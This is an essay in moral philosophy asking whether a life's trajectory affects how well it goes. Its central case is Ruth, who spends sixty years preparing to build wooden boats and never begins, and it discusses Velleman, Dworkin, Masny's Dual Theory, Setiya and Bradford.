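Someone who thinks a life is worth the sum of its moments could use these results to argue that the preference for the rising life isn't evidence that it is better. The average of the best moment and the last is (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the rising life, (2, 4, 6, 8), and (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 for the falling life, (8, 6, 4, 2). If people judge lives the way the students judged cold water, they would prefer the rising life whether or not it was better. Philosophers call this a *debunking* argument, because it explains a belief by something unrelated to its truth.

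How well it works depends partly on whether the experiments held the total fixed.

| What people judged | Same total? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or 90 seconds in cold water | No, the longer trial has more pain | 69% chose the longer trial |
| A wonderful life, with or without extra mild years | No, the extra years add to it | People rated the shorter life higher |
| A French and a Greek dinner | Same dinners | 57% put the French dinner last |
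| An aunt and friends on successive weekends | Same visits | 90% saw the aunt first |
| A rising or a falling salary | Same pay, before interest | 83% chose the rising salary |
| 30 massages over eight years | Same number | 46% spread them evenly |

The clearest errors come from the experiments with unequal totals. Choosing the longer cold-water trial looks like a mistake because it contains more pain and nothing to make up for it. The students ignored the length of the pain, which everyone agrees is relevant. Preferring a rising life to a falling one is not the same kind of mistake, because the two lives contain equal amounts of good. People who prefer the rising life are responding to the order of events, which only some philosophers think is irrelevant.

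The debunker can reply that one habit of judgment may cause both reactions. This has some support, since Loewenstein and Prelec report that Varey and Kahneman, whose participants had neglected duration, also found a strong preference for decreasing discomfort when the total was the same. Such a habit would make people's reactions unreliable evidence about order, though it wouldn't show that order is irrelevant. But the even spread of massages suggests that the preference for improvement depends partly on how the question is asked, which a general habit of favouring good endings wouldn't obviously predict.

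It also matters whether people keep the preference after reflection. The preference for the longer cold-water trial seems unlikely to last, since hardly anyone would refuse a towel to keep their hand in cold water. Velleman and Kauppinen still prefer the rising life after years of thinking about it, knowing that both lives contain the same total well-being. Other philosophers don't. In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano (2025) object to a widely used ethics textbook that treats the intuition as hard to resist.

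Even people who keep the preference may not have accepted that the totals are equal. Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that people read the series (2, 3, 4) as the start of (2, 3, 4, 5...) and (4, 3, 2) as the start of (4, 3, 2, 1...), even when experimenters tell them not to. A completed life should be less open to this, because nothing comes after it. But readers may still add feelings that aren't included in the numbers. *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better* (Urban, 2025) describes four experiments in Norway and the United States in which people predicted more happiness and meaning in their future than they remembered from their past. Someone who expects life to improve will probably be disappointed if it gets worse, and readers who imagine living the declining life may count that disappointment against it. The experiments didn't ask anyone to compare lives, so this is only a possible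 explanation.

Similar doubts arise in medicine, where doctors could act on these judgments. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether a doctor should prolong a painful procedure unnecessarily if a milder ending would make the patient judge it less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would agree to extra pain just to have a better memory of the procedure, but that most who had been through both versions would choose the longer one. They don't think it is obvious which preference a doctor should respect.

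*Severity and Temporality in Healthcare Priority Setting* compares two illnesses that each take away the equivalent of 17.5 healthy years. One lowers a person's quality of life from 1 to 0.8 for 17.5 years and then to 0.2 for another 17.5. The other has the same two stages in reverse order. If a health service counted the worsening illness as more severe because of its shape, it would pay more to treat those patients even while they were much better off than the others. This is a good reason not to use the shape of an illness to decide who gets treatment now, but it doesn't show that both patients' lives go equally well.

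The preference between the two politicians' lives is harder to debunk this way. Both lives score (3, 3, 8, 8), so they have the same best moment and the same last one, and anyone who judged by those moments would be indifferent between winning the election and winning the lottery. Someone who thinks a life's value is the sum of the value of its moments needs another explanation for why people prefer the election, such as admiration for hard work. Duration neglect is a stronger objection to the claim that a rise is good in itself than to the narrative account.

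### Retelling one's own life

*Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life* (Rogers, Chicas and colleagues, 2023) uses a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell found in many cultures. A hero sets out on a quest, overcomes challenges with the help of allies, and returns changed and able to help others. In a survey of 592 Americans, people who saw their own lives this way also found them more meaningful. This may help the narrative account, but it is partly unsurprising, since the questions about the hero's journey included one about whether the person's life had a clear objective.

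In a later experiment with 449 people, Rogers and colleagues tested whether the plot itself made a difference. One group wrote about seven elements of the journey as they appeared in their own lives, in order, and then described themselves as a hero on an epic journey. A second group responded to the same seven prompts in random order, after reading that they were unconnected. A third wrote about episodes in which they were an "epic hero", and a control group did none of these tasks. Participants then rated how meaningful their lives were.

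| Group | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Hero's journey, in order | 5.73 |
| Same prompts, random order | 5.46 |
| Heroic episodes | 5.49 |
| Control | 5.20 |

The retelling group scored a little under half a standard deviation above the control group, a moderate effect. Its lead over the group with random prompts was half as large, and a lead at least that large would arise by chance about nine times in a hundred if the plot made no difference. Rogers and colleagues point out that, with the groups combined, both the elements and the heroic frame raised the ratings. But the experiment gives only weak evidence that arranging the elements into a story adds to the effect of thinking about them.

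The experiment also tests something different from what Kauppinen claims. Any connections between a participant's early efforts and later successes existed before the writing, and the experiment measured only how people felt after describing them.

In another of the studies, 275 people either retold their lives or did a control task, then looked at 30 strings of letters, half of which followed a hidden pattern. Those who had retold their lives picked out more strings as fitting the pattern, 12.3 on average against 11.1, but were no better at telling which ones did. So a person who finishes the retelling convinced that her wasted years were leading somewhere may be right, but her conviction is poor evidence of it.

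The retelling may still have done people some good. In one study, 267 people each described an important personal problem. Those who then retold their lives as a hero's journey reported coping with the problem more resiliently the next day than the control group (5.60 versus 5.22 on a seven-point scale). If the effect lasts, a hedonist can count the benefit in the days that follow without supposing that the story made the earlier years more valuable.

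## What goes wrong in a life spent preparing?

At twenty, Ruth decides to build wooden boats. She has no money and can't cut a straight joint, so she takes a job keeping the books for a timber merchant and goes to evening classes. By thirty-five she is a competent joiner with some savings. By fifty she has paid off her house, rented a shed by the river and filled it with good oak, and her practice joints are better than her teacher's. Her last years are comfortable. On Saturdays she goes to the shed to sharpen her chisels and turn the timber, and she still means to start. She dies at eighty without starting a boat.

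Suppose we divide her adult life into four fifteen-year stretches and score each for momentary well-being. As her skill and security grow, she gets (2, 4, 6, 8), the same scores as the rising life.

Nell takes the same classes and starts building at thirty-five. She launches thirty boats and, like Ruth, dies at eighty. The launches delight her, but customers pay late and the work ruins her back, so suppose she is exactly as well off as Ruth in every stretch. On the plain sum, each life is worth 20. If every point of improvement adds half a point, as in the simple version of Glasgow's view, each is worth 23. A woman who built boats for sixty years at a steady 5 would get 20 on both measures, so on Glasgow's view Ruth's life was better than hers.

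Velleman's example of the two politicians already showed that a list of scores doesn't distinguish earned success from luck. Ruth's case is harder because her scores rise through preparation, as she acquires the skill and money for something she never does.

Some people will say that nothing went wrong. Ruth's savings gave her peace of mind and her skill gave her pride, and the scores already include both. Anyone who thinks Nell's life went better has to explain what Ruth's life lacked.

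### Means without an end

Velleman holds that the value of a means isn't added to the value of its end. Ruth's practice would have got its value from the boats, but there were none. The only value left is her enjoyment of practising and whatever else it brought her, and the 20 already includes both.

Some means are worth having even if nobody ever uses them. People buy fire extinguishers hoping never to use them, and one that hangs on a wall for forty years wasn't a waste of money. Ruth's savings were partly like this, since they protected her against illness and unemployment whether or not she spent them. Her joinery was different, because she learned it hoping to build boats.

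This explains why her preparation earns no extra credit, but it gives no reason to deduct anything. Aristotle's argument at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* seems to offer one. Bridle-makers, he observes, work for the sake of riding, and riding serves the general who has a war to win. He argues that such a series has to stop somewhere. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, they would go on choosing for ever, and their desire would be "empty and vain". (Critics have often pointed out that every series could stop somewhere without all of them stopping at the same place, though Aristotle goes on to look for a single highest good.)

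Ruth sharpens chisels to cut joints and cuts joints to build boats, and her chain of purposes ends there because she thinks a good boat is worth building for its own sake. But she never built one. Aristotle's argument counts instead against a man who, for example, earns money to invest it, invests it to earn more, and has no idea what any of it is for.

A later passage in the same book fits Ruth better. Aristotle denies that having a virtue is enough for a good life, because a person could have it while asleep or while doing nothing for a lifetime. He says the crowns at the Olympic Games go to the people who compete, not to the strongest people present. He is talking about virtue rather than joinery, and Ruth did use her skill on practice pieces. But those pieces were roughly like training runs for a race, and she never built a boat.

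### Effort and investment

On Velleman's account, Ruth's efforts count against her life because they came to nothing. In a footnote in *Well-Being and Time*, he quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor on Marcel Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, whose narrator finally sees that the years he thought he had wasted were preparation for the book he is about to write. Ruth's case looks like the reverse, since she would have called her years preparation until the week she died, and they turned out to be wasted.

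It is less clear how bad Velleman should think this is. He says a life in which someone conceives, pursues and fulfills ambitions may be better than one in which they keep discarding and replacing them. Ruth never discarded hers. If she had given up on boats at forty and become a good choral singer, she would have abandoned twenty years of effort but fulfilled a later ambition. Velleman doesn't rank these two lives, and it isn't obvious that sticking with the boats was better.

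In *Life's Dominion*, a book about abortion and euthanasia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1993) offers a way to measure the waste. He first considers counting the years a person loses by dying early. By that measure, a baby's death is worse than a teenager's, though most people think the opposite. It would also give people as much reason to grieve over contraception as over an early death, since both result in less life than there might have been.

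Dworkin thinks this measure fails because it leaves out the past. An adolescent has made plans and formed attachments, and other people have put years of love and training into her. Her death frustrates that investment. If most people graphed how tragic death is at each age, he says, the line would climb until late childhood or early adolescence, stay level until at least early middle age, and then fall, because older people have usually got back much of what they put in.

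Nell's line would fall in this way as she launched her boats. Ruth's would eventually fall too, even though she kept investing and got little back, because Dworkin adds that death frustrates a life less if the investment has already produced as much as it was ever likely to. By the time Ruth was eighty, nobody expected any boats, so her death did little further damage. The damage came earlier and more gradually. Dworkin allows for this too, listing poverty, bad luck, lack of training, irredeemable mistakes and misconceived projects among the other ways a life can be frustrated. Ruth's sixty years of training might count as a misconceived project.

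This idea is difficult to use against Ruth's life because Dworkin is measuring the waste of a life's intrinsic value, which he separates from its value to the person living it. He compares the loss of a human life to the destruction of great art, which can be a shame without harming anyone in particular. So one could agree that Ruth's life was partly a waste and still deny that it was any worse for her.

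The measure also seems to favour people who never try. A bookkeeper with Ruth's scores but no interest in boats would have had no such investment to frustrate. Kauppinen's formula similarly counts a setback as worse for someone who has worked hard. That seems right about disappointment, but it is harder to believe that Ruth's life would have been better if she had never wanted anything so much.

### What she could have had

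In *Wasted Potential*, Masny (2022) compares people with what they themselves could have been. His main example is Sophie Germain, a French mathematician of the early nineteenth century. She came from a wealthy family and had good relationships, refined pleasures and important achievements. But her parents tried to discourage her interest in mathematics, the École Polytechnique refused to admit women, and other mathematicians regularly ignored her work.

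Masny finds Germain's life both heartening and tragic, and he says neither reaction goes away when he thinks about it longer. People also have mixed feelings about a life with a lot of pleasure and a lot of pain, but he thinks those feelings settle once they have worked out the balance. He concludes that how good a life is for someone depends on two things, her level of well-being and how far she realises her potential. He calls this the *Dual Theory*. It conflicts with the additive view and most forms of holism, which assume that only what actually happened in a life can make it better or worse.

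Low potential can also make a modest life look better. Suppose you overhear a woman in a café saying that her son Billy rarely leaves the house, hardly talks to anyone and has no interest in anything, though lately he seems to be growing attached to his brother. His life sounds mediocre. Then you learn that Billy is a boy with a serious cognitive impairment, and that this bond is probably as good as it could be. Masny thinks Billy's life now seems less bad for him, even though you have learned nothing new about his well-being. That last claim is doubtful, because most people would assume that a teenager who hardly talks to anyone is lonely and bored, and Billy may be neither.

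Masny also uses a thought experiment called the crib test, in which a parent looks at a sleeping newborn and hopes it will have a very good life. Whatever a rational and loving parent wants for the baby's own sake is presumably part of a good life. Love, achievement and pleasure are the usual answers, and Masny thinks a parent would eventually add that the child should realise its potential. If so, no fixed amount of love and achievement is enough for an excellent life, because a gifted child needs more. If Germain's sister Angelique had just as much well-being but no gift for mathematics, Masny thinks her life was better than Germain's.

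The test is less decisive than it looks. A parent could want a child to realise its potential only because the parent knows that children who use their gifts tend to achieve more and enjoy it.

It also follows that someone would be better off with less potential if her life would go exactly the same way. Masny accepts this, and thinks people resist it partly because they imagine a musician losing her talent, which would be more like a career-ending injury. He adds that people can be glad to learn that they never had a chance. The basketball player Michael Jordan retired in 1998 after winning his sixth championship, and still finds it maddening that he could have won a seventh. Masny expects that Jordan would be pleased to hear that his body couldn't have managed another season. Ruth's family might likewise be relieved to learn that her hands would never have been steady enough to work on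 a hull. But they might be relieved only because they had one less thing to regret, not because they thought her life had gone any better.

Masny defines a person's potential as the highest level of well-being she could have reached without a significant change in her own constitution. This can be higher than what she could easily have reached, since Germain couldn't easily have done better in a society so hostile to women scientists. It can also be higher than what she believed she could reach, since Germain probably underestimated herself. Billy's potential is low even though he might have been born without his impairment, because that would have been a significant change in his constitution.

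The theory also has to combine well-being and potential. On what Masny calls the Addition Model, people get a bonus for the potential they realise. On the Subtraction Model, they pay a penalty for the potential they don't. He prefers the second, because a bonus could make a life with a little pain and nothing good in it worth living, as long as it couldn't have been much better. In its simplest form, with W for a person's well-being and P for her potential, the Subtraction Model makes the value of her life

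V = W − (P − W)

The value of a life with positive well-being can then fall below zero. Masny welcomes this result. He thinks that a typical human who lived the short, monotonous life of a pet mouse would not have a life worth living, though a mouse with the same level of well-being might. He also describes Eve, who could qualify for the Olympic marathon but skips the trials and narrowly wins a small local race. He thinks the talent she leaves unused outweighs her win. For readers who find this too harsh, he suggests V = W²/P, under which unused potential always lowers the value of a life but never makes it negative.

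### Ruth's potential

Masny thinks his theory explains why people prefer lives that improve over time. In one example, a philosopher named Adam writes his best article just after graduate school, and his work slowly gets worse. In another, he starts with a routine article and keeps improving. In the first career, the early success shows what Adam could already do, so each weaker article widens the gap between his potential and his work. In the second, his potential grows as his work improves, so the gap stays small. If a mathematician peaks at thirty, her later decline isn't tragic, because by fifty she can no longer do what she once did.

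This argument changes the meaning of potential. Adam is the same man in both careers, so under the definition given for whole lives, his highest possible well-being is the same in each. Masny assumes that his total well-being is also the same, which would make the two lives equally good. The argument works only if potential means the well-being a person could have had at each stage, given how far he had developed by then.

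On that understanding of potential, suppose that Ruth couldn't have done better than 2 in her first fifteen years, but that her growing skill would have let her reach 7, 9 and 10 after that.

| Life | Well-being | Potential | Total gap | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 7, 9, 10 | 8 | 12 |
| A late developer | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 20 |
| An athlete who peaks early | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 20 |

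The athlete's declining life is better than Ruth's improving one, because the athlete did as well as possible at every age. Masny makes a similar judgment about an imagined Albert Einstein who spends twenty years as a patent clerk, instead of two, before publishing his ideas. He thinks such a life would be worse than one that began with a breakthrough and declined as the person's abilities did.

But the same calculation gives Nell 12. She has Ruth's scores, and if she is as gifted and well trained as Ruth, she has Ruth's potential too. The Dual Theory measures unrealised potential in units of well-being, so if the boats made no difference to Nell's well-being, they make no difference to how much potential she realised. Masny would probably object to the assumption that the scores are equal, since he counts achievement as part of well-being. But then the Dual Theory counts the missing boats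 twice, because each point of well-being that Ruth misses lowers W by one and widens the gap by one, which takes two points off the value of her life. The additive view would already have ranked her below Nell because her W is lower.

### Does unused potential make a life worse?

Fletcher (2024), in *Not Living My Best Life*, agrees that Germain's life prompts mixed feelings, but he thinks there is a simpler explanation. Her life went well, and it could have gone much better. People can be pleased about the first fact and sorry about the second without supposing that the second made her actual life worse. The Dual Theory instead adds the two judgments together to reach a single verdict. If the separate judgments behind that verdict can explain the mixed feelings, then the two ordinary judgments explain them equally well.

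Masny had considered this explanation and rejected it because of Billy. If the only new fact about Billy is a comparison with what he could have had, people who revise their opinion of his life are making a mistake, and Masny doesn't think they are.

Fletcher replies with a different case. Megan lives a rich and successful life before anyone has invented soccer. She could have been the greatest player of all time, but no one, including her, knows this. Her twin, Twegan, differs only in some small way that would have kept her from succeeding at the sport. Megan's friend Fregan has a slightly better life than either. The table shows Fletcher's illustrative scores for the three, and the last column adds the results of the gentler formula, W²/P.

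| Person | Well-being | Potential | W − (P − W) | W²/P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megan | 10 | 25 | −5 | 4 |
| Twegan | 10 | 12 | 8 | 8.3 |
| Fregan | 12 | 20 | 4 | 7.2 |

Fletcher thinks it is reasonable to rank Fregan first and to be indifferent between the twins. The Dual Theory instead ranks Twegan first and Megan last, and implies that Megan's life isn't worth living. The gentler formula avoids giving her life a negative value but keeps the same ranking. This is a strong objection, because almost everyone has talents for things nobody has invented yet, and it is hard to believe that this makes their lives worse.

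He also argues that if the Dual Theory were true, people could hardly ever know that a life had gone well, because they would need to know the best life the person could have had. Masny anticipated this worry and answered that nobody can report their lifetime total of pleasure either. But anyone can tell that some lives contain a lot of pleasure without knowing the exact total, while it is much harder to tell whether a happy dentist could have been a great composer.

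The objection about Megan doesn't apply to Ruth, who knew what she might do and worked towards it for sixty years. This suggests that unused potential bothers people mainly when the person wanted to use it. Zhou (2024) argues in the thesis *Well-being, Meaning, and Wasted Potential* that wasted potential is just lost meaning, and that Masny conflates well-being with meaning. Germain had plenty of well-being but lost a deeper engagement with mathematics. On this view, a good life needs a balance between well-being and meaning, and there is no need to treat potential as a separate value.

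That explains why people feel sorry for Germain and not for Megan, provided Megan found enough meaning elsewhere. Its implications for Ruth are less clear. According to Zhou, a life gains meaning when people exercise their abilities in worthwhile pursuits, whether or not they reach their goal. Ruth exercised hers every Saturday, so if mastering joinery is worthwhile in itself, her life had a good deal of meaning, and the explanation again leaves out the boats.

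### Something to prepare for

Ruth and Megan differ in a kind of desire that the philosopher Bernard Williams described. He thought most desires are conditional on staying alive. People want a roof and a decent meal because they expect to be around to need them. Other desires are *categorical*, meaning they give a person a reason to stay alive. A ground project is built on categorical desires. According to *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Williams thinks such a project is closely tied to a person's existence, gives her life meaning and carries her into the future. It needn't be selfish, and it can conflict radically with morality.

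Williams (1981), in *Persons, Character and Morality*, says the concerns that keep people going may be fairly everyday. He thinks one good sign that someone's life has a point is that she never has to ask whether it does.

Suppose that Ruth had never thought of boats. She saves, keeps fit, learns languages and takes courses so that she will be ready for whatever comes up. Everything she acquires will be useful if she goes on living, but it doesn't give her a reason to. Like the man who earns in order to invest, she has desires that are empty in Aristotle's sense. She may be perfectly cheerful. But nobody can say that she failed to reach her goal, because she wasn't preparing for anything in particular.

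The Ruth who wants to build boats does seem to have a ground project. It kept her going for sixty years, and it may have done so better than if she had finished a boat, since she would then have had to find another project. So Williams's idea explains what Ruth would have lost by giving up, but it gives no reason to think less of her life because she never started.

The boats may not really have been her project. She had oak stacked, money in the bank and nothing stopping her, but she spent thirty years turning timber. Perhaps she mainly liked being someone who was about to build a boat, as Augustus, in Seneca's account, liked the thought of leisure.

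### Three ways of never beginning

The scores don't show why Ruth never began. She might have planned to start on her fiftieth birthday and died the week before. She might have had everything she needed by thirty-five and found a reason to wait every year after that. Or she might have loved the evening classes and the Saturdays in the shed so much that she was as happy at twenty-five as at seventy-five, and scored (8, 8, 8, 8).

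| What might count against her life | Died just before starting | Could have started at any time | Enjoyed every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower total well-being | Yes, she lost thirty years | No | No |
| Wasted effort | Yes | Yes, and avoidably | Doubtful |
| Frustrated investment | Yes | Yes | Less clearly |
| Unrealised potential | Yes | Yes | Only by a small margin |
| Lack of a ground project | No | Possibly | No |

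The Ruth who died at forty-nine did nothing wrong. Her two stretches total 6, and on the additive view her death deprived her of the 14 points that the next thirty years would have brought. She would have lost the same 14 points if she had planned to spend those years at home with the radio on and would have enjoyed them equally. Dworkin can explain why her death seems worse because she had spent thirty years getting ready. Masny can say that her death left more of her potential unrealised. He compares being killed by a bus to missing one, except that someone who dies also misses every later opportunity.

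Hersch and Weltman would say that this Ruth's preparation was not wasted, because she could reasonably expect it to help. That seems fair to her as a planner. But whoever clears out the shed will probably feel that the stacked oak makes her death sadder, and Hersch and Weltman's theory gives no reason to think that the oak made her life worse.

The Ruth who could have started at any time fares worse on their theory. At thirty-five she could reasonably expect to build boats soon, and that hope gave her practice value. By sixty, after waiting twenty-five years for no good reason, she could no longer reasonably expect it, and her practice lost that value from then on. She also made the same mistake every year for forty-five years, and Velleman says in another footnote to *Well-Being and Time* that repeating a mistake makes a worse life story than making different mistakes with equally bad results.

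The Dual Theory can't account for this difference. Masny treats how easily a person could have done better as irrelevant. That is right for Germain, but it means that an obstacle nobody could overcome and a habit of dithering do the same harm if they leave the same gap. Many people will think worse of the Ruth who dithered, but part of that reaction is probably blame, and a person can be to blame without being worse off. Most people choosing for a friend would rather she lived another thirty comfortable years and never built a boat than died at forty-nine with a date in her diary.

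The Ruth who enjoyed every day has a total of 32, well above Nell's 20. If building boats would have brought her to 36, the Dual Theory puts the value of her life at 32 − 4 = 28, still far above Nell's 12. The charge of wasted effort is also weak, because effort is wasted when someone puts up with it for a result that never comes, and Ruth would have gone to the shed anyway. An objector would have to say that she lost something by never building a boat, even though her days were as good as days get.

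One way to find out is to imagine that a doctor tells her at seventy that her hands will never be fit to build a boat. If the news devastates her, the boats mattered to her all along, and her pleasant Saturdays had depended on a hope that would never come true. If she shrugs and goes to the shed that weekend as usual, it is hard to say what she missed.

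## Is the good in arriving or in the pursuit?

The novelist Robert Louis Stevenson would probably have said that this Ruth missed very little. In his essay "El Dorado" (1878), he wrote that "to travel hopefully is a better thing than to arrive", and that the true success is to labour. He thought people live happily when one thing leads to another without end. He tells of a young man who finished the works of Thomas Carlyle and asked in dismay whether he had only the daily papers left to read. He adds that the historian Edward Gibbon felt joy for only a few moments after finishing *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, and then felt melancholy.

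If Stevenson is right, the version of Ruth who loved her Saturdays had the best of boatbuilding and avoided the disappointment of finishing. But he was praising travel and labour, and a woman who spends thirty years getting ready may have done neither.

### The disappointment of getting there

Many writers have shared Stevenson's suspicion of success, and Landau (1995) collects some of them in *The Paradox of the End*. The French philosopher Blaise Pascal wrote that people prefer the hunt to the capture. The German dramatist Gotthold Lessing said that if God let him choose between the complete truth and the striving for it, he would take the striving.

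Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century German pessimist, thought that wanting something hurts, and that people who get what they want soon grow bored and have to find something else to want. Stevenson agreed that satisfaction fades, but he enjoyed the wanting.

The faster satisfaction fades, the more it matters whether the preparation is pleasant. The musician who practises grimly at level 4 for ten years would otherwise have lived all thirty years at level 5, for a total of 150. If she gets into the orchestra but her joy lasts one year at level 8 before she sinks back to 5, her total is 40 + 8 + 95 = 143, and she would have been better off never taking up the instrument. If the joy lasts four years, her total is 40 + 32 + 80 = 152, and the practice is just worth it. So anyone who half believes Schopenhauer's view that satisfaction fades quickly should care a great deal about whether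 the preparation is pleasant, though Schopenhauer himself thought it never was.

Stevenson's examples favor his argument, though. Gibbon had finished writing a book and the young man had finished reading one, so success ended what each of them enjoyed. For the musician, the playing starts with success. Stevenson half admits this when he says that marriage ends a couple's courtship but the true love story begins at the altar.

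Alasdair MacIntyre, who sees a good life as a quest, concludes provisionally in *After Virtue* (1981) that it is the life spent in seeking the good life. He thinks that people learn what they are looking for by coping with the dangers and distractions they meet on the way, whereas a miner prospecting for gold already knows what gold is. Landau points out that many philosophers and religions have offered people a goal that nobody can fully reach, so that they can always get closer to it. His examples include Plato on wisdom and Kant on the ideals that guide reason.

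In MacIntyre's account, a quest has no final arrival, but it still needs progress. If someone searched for sixty years and understood no more about how to live than when she began, he would hardly call her life good just because she had kept looking. He says that quests can fail, and that people can abandon them or fritter them away.

### Projects that end when they succeed

Kieran Setiya, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more precise complaint about success. In midlife he had the career he wanted and found it strangely hollow. He would publish a paper and write another, and teach students until they graduated and then teach more. Each success was sensible, but together they didn't seem to add up to anything. Kauppinen explains in *Against Seizing the Day* that Setiya didn't doubt that philosophy was worth doing or expect to fail at it.

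He blames the structure of the activities. A *telic* activity, like writing a paper or walking to work, aims at an end point and is over when the person reaches it. An *atelic* activity, like going for a stroll, has no end point, so you can stop doing it but can't complete it. He told MIT News, in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis*, that spending time with friends, reading and being a parent are also atelic.

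The words come from linguistics, but the distinction goes back to Aristotle. In the *Metaphysics*, he observes that someone who is seeing a thing has already seen it, while someone who is building a house hasn't yet built it. He calls seeing a complete activity and building a mere process. He also counts learning as a process, and walking, because people walk from one place to another. Setiya's favourite atelic activity is a walk with no destination, so the same steps can be of either kind, depending on the walker's aim.

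Setiya thinks a life built around telic activities undermines itself, because each success removes from it something that made it worth living. He compares this to making friends "for the sake of saying goodbye". He thinks projects have value of their own, but recommends also attending to the atelic activity that accompanies each of them. While he writes a book, for example, he is also thinking about philosophy, which he can value for itself. He is already doing it as he writes, and he can go on doing it after the book is finished.

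Kauppinen has three objections. The simplest concerns a man who gives up his projects for strolls, marijuana and evenings with friends. If a succession of accomplishments looks futile from a distance, a succession of non-accomplishments looks no better. Setiya doesn't recommend this life either, but the second objection applies to the life he does recommend. A philosopher who works hard on a puzzle has to take it seriously, which is hard if she believes it makes no difference whether she solves it. Lastly, Kauppinen thinks futility spreads from a goal to the work done for it. An accountant may do beautiful mathematics in order to swindle pensioners, and if she starts to doubt the point of her life, telling her to concentrate on the mathematics won't help.

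The objection about the puzzle is good, but the others are weaker. Strolls don't merit the pride and admiration that Kauppinen associates with a meaningful life, but they may still be very good for the person taking them. The accountant's aim is wicked, which could spoil the activity in a way that a merely unimportant aim would not. Hardly anyone thinks a checkmate matters in itself, yet people have good reason to spend an evening trying for one.

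Kauppinen more usefully suggests putting what he calls *reflexive* projects beside those that end. In his example, Lisa runs a dog shelter as a volunteer. She can stop, but she can't finish, because people keep abandoning dogs. Unlike strolling, running the shelter has an aim beyond itself, and she can do it well or badly. Kauppinen argues that many projects with an end point succeed only if they lead to a reflexive one. For example, someone who struggles for years to win a throne and then governs badly might as well not have bothered.

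This fits the orchestra example better than Stevenson's remark does. Winning the audition is telic and over in a morning, but the musician wanted to win so that she could play well with eighty other people for twenty years, an activity that is never finished. Most of what she gets from arriving is that activity, so Setiya's complaint about success applies only to winning the audition.

### Having something to do

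Chess players need to want checkmate, or there would be no game to enjoy. Harry Frankfurt (2009) opens *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* with the familiar view that means get their value from the ends they serve. In his lecture *Some Mysteries of Love* (2000), he argues that people who stop there wrongly assume an end matters only because of what it would be like to achieve it. He thinks it also matters to people simply to have ends.

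Frankfurt starts from Aristotle's point that nothing is truly useful to someone who wants nothing for its own sake. He claims that people need something useful to do, whatever their aims are, because without it they would be dreadfully bored. He thinks boredom is worse than an unpleasant feeling. A bored person's attention blurs, she stops noticing differences between things, and in the extreme case she falls asleep. Frankfurt concludes that the dread of boredom is a form of self-preservation, in which a person tries to keep her own mind alive.

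If he is right, useful work is worth doing for its own sake because it is useful, and a final end is also a means because it makes useful work possible. Nell, who launched thirty boats, wanted each boat for its own sake, but wanting them also gave her a reason to go down to the yard on a wet Monday.

Landau warns that if someone realises she wants a goal only to have something to do, the goal stops seeming important, and working towards it then seems pointless too. He illustrates this with a new ending to the myth of Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push a rock uphill for ever. One day the rock stays at the top. Sisyphus sleeps, admires the view and enjoys his victory over the gods. Then he grows restless, and eventually he pushes the rock down himself and starts again.

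Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, offers a solution by separating a person's reasons for choosing an end from her reasons for pursuing it. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has no idea which. She settles on surgery partly because she needs something to devote herself to. Years later she cares about surgery for its own sake, and her teenage wish for a career no longer motivates her, because she satisfied it when she chose one. Schmidtz admits that some people go on treating their careers as a way to keep busy, but his argument requires only that it be possible for others not to.

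Frankfurt gives a similar answer about love. If a man tells a woman that loving her makes his life worth living, she won't normally conclude that he is using her, since he gets that benefit only by caring about her for her own sake. Similarly, a woman who needs something to do can get it from building a boat only if she really wants to build one, in which case she will mind whether it ever floats. So although Frankfurt gives the pursuit a value of its own, his argument can't show that arriving doesn't matter.

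### What success adds

Gwen Bradford (2016), summarising her book *Achievement* in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that achievements have to be difficult. She compares climbing Everest with taking a helicopter to the summit, which gives the same view. For her, an achievement is a difficult process that a person carries out competently and that culminates in some product. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying a pair of shoes is an achievement for a man with one arm. The competence requirement rules out flukes but not ordinary luck.

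An achievement can be valuable even if its product isn't. Being at the top of a mountain or past a finishing line is no great good. Bradford thinks achievements are valuable mainly because they exercise two central human capacities, reason and the will, and difficult things exercise the will most. One objection is that people don't look for harder ways to do their laundry. She replies by pointing to hobbies, since people bake bread and take up carpentry when they could buy better bread and better tables.

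On this account, Ruth's learning joinery was an achievement because it was difficult, she did it competently, and she ended up making better joints than her teacher's. In *Failure*, Bradford goes further and says that many failures are achievements too, since someone can work skilfully at something hard and still miss her goal.

She still thinks it matters whether people succeed. In *Failure* she adds that the purpose of practical reasoning is to attain ends, so attaining them is good over and above the effort. She also distinguishes missing an end from getting what one was trying to avoid. An elite marathon runner who wants to win a medal and avoid a lower place fails if she comes seventh. If a tornado makes the officials cancel the race just after the start, she has neither succeeded nor failed.

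That difference fits two of the Ruths. The one who died at forty-nine, a week before she meant to start, is like the runner in the cancelled race. The one who could have started at any time presumably wanted to be a boatbuilder rather than a bookkeeper with a hobby, but she stayed a bookkeeper. Bradford could count this as bad in itself, and not just as the absence of something good, but only if Ruth had that contrast in mind, at least implicitly. She might have thought of her job as a perfectly good second best.

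In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2018) thinks that Bradford still gives the product too little credit. She adapts an example from Virginia Woolf about a brother and sister in Elizabethan England who are equally gifted poets. William goes to school and then to London, and writes masterpieces. Judith does housework, marries against her will and writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's account, if Judith struggled harder than William, her achievement is in one respect greater than his, and greater than it would have been if she had had an easier life and written better poems. Hirji finds this hard to accept because it seems to miss what Judith lost, which was the chance to use her gift fully. Hirji argues that some abilities can be fully expressed only in a product of a certain quality.

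Hirji considers a reply Bradford could give, that the value of the poems does add to the value of William's achievement, but not to the part that comes from its being an achievement. But the point about ability is the best reason so far for thinking that Ruth missed something by not building a boat, even if she was happy. She could cut a perfect joint on the bench, but she never found out whether she could make the hundreds of joints in a hull fit together and keep the water out.

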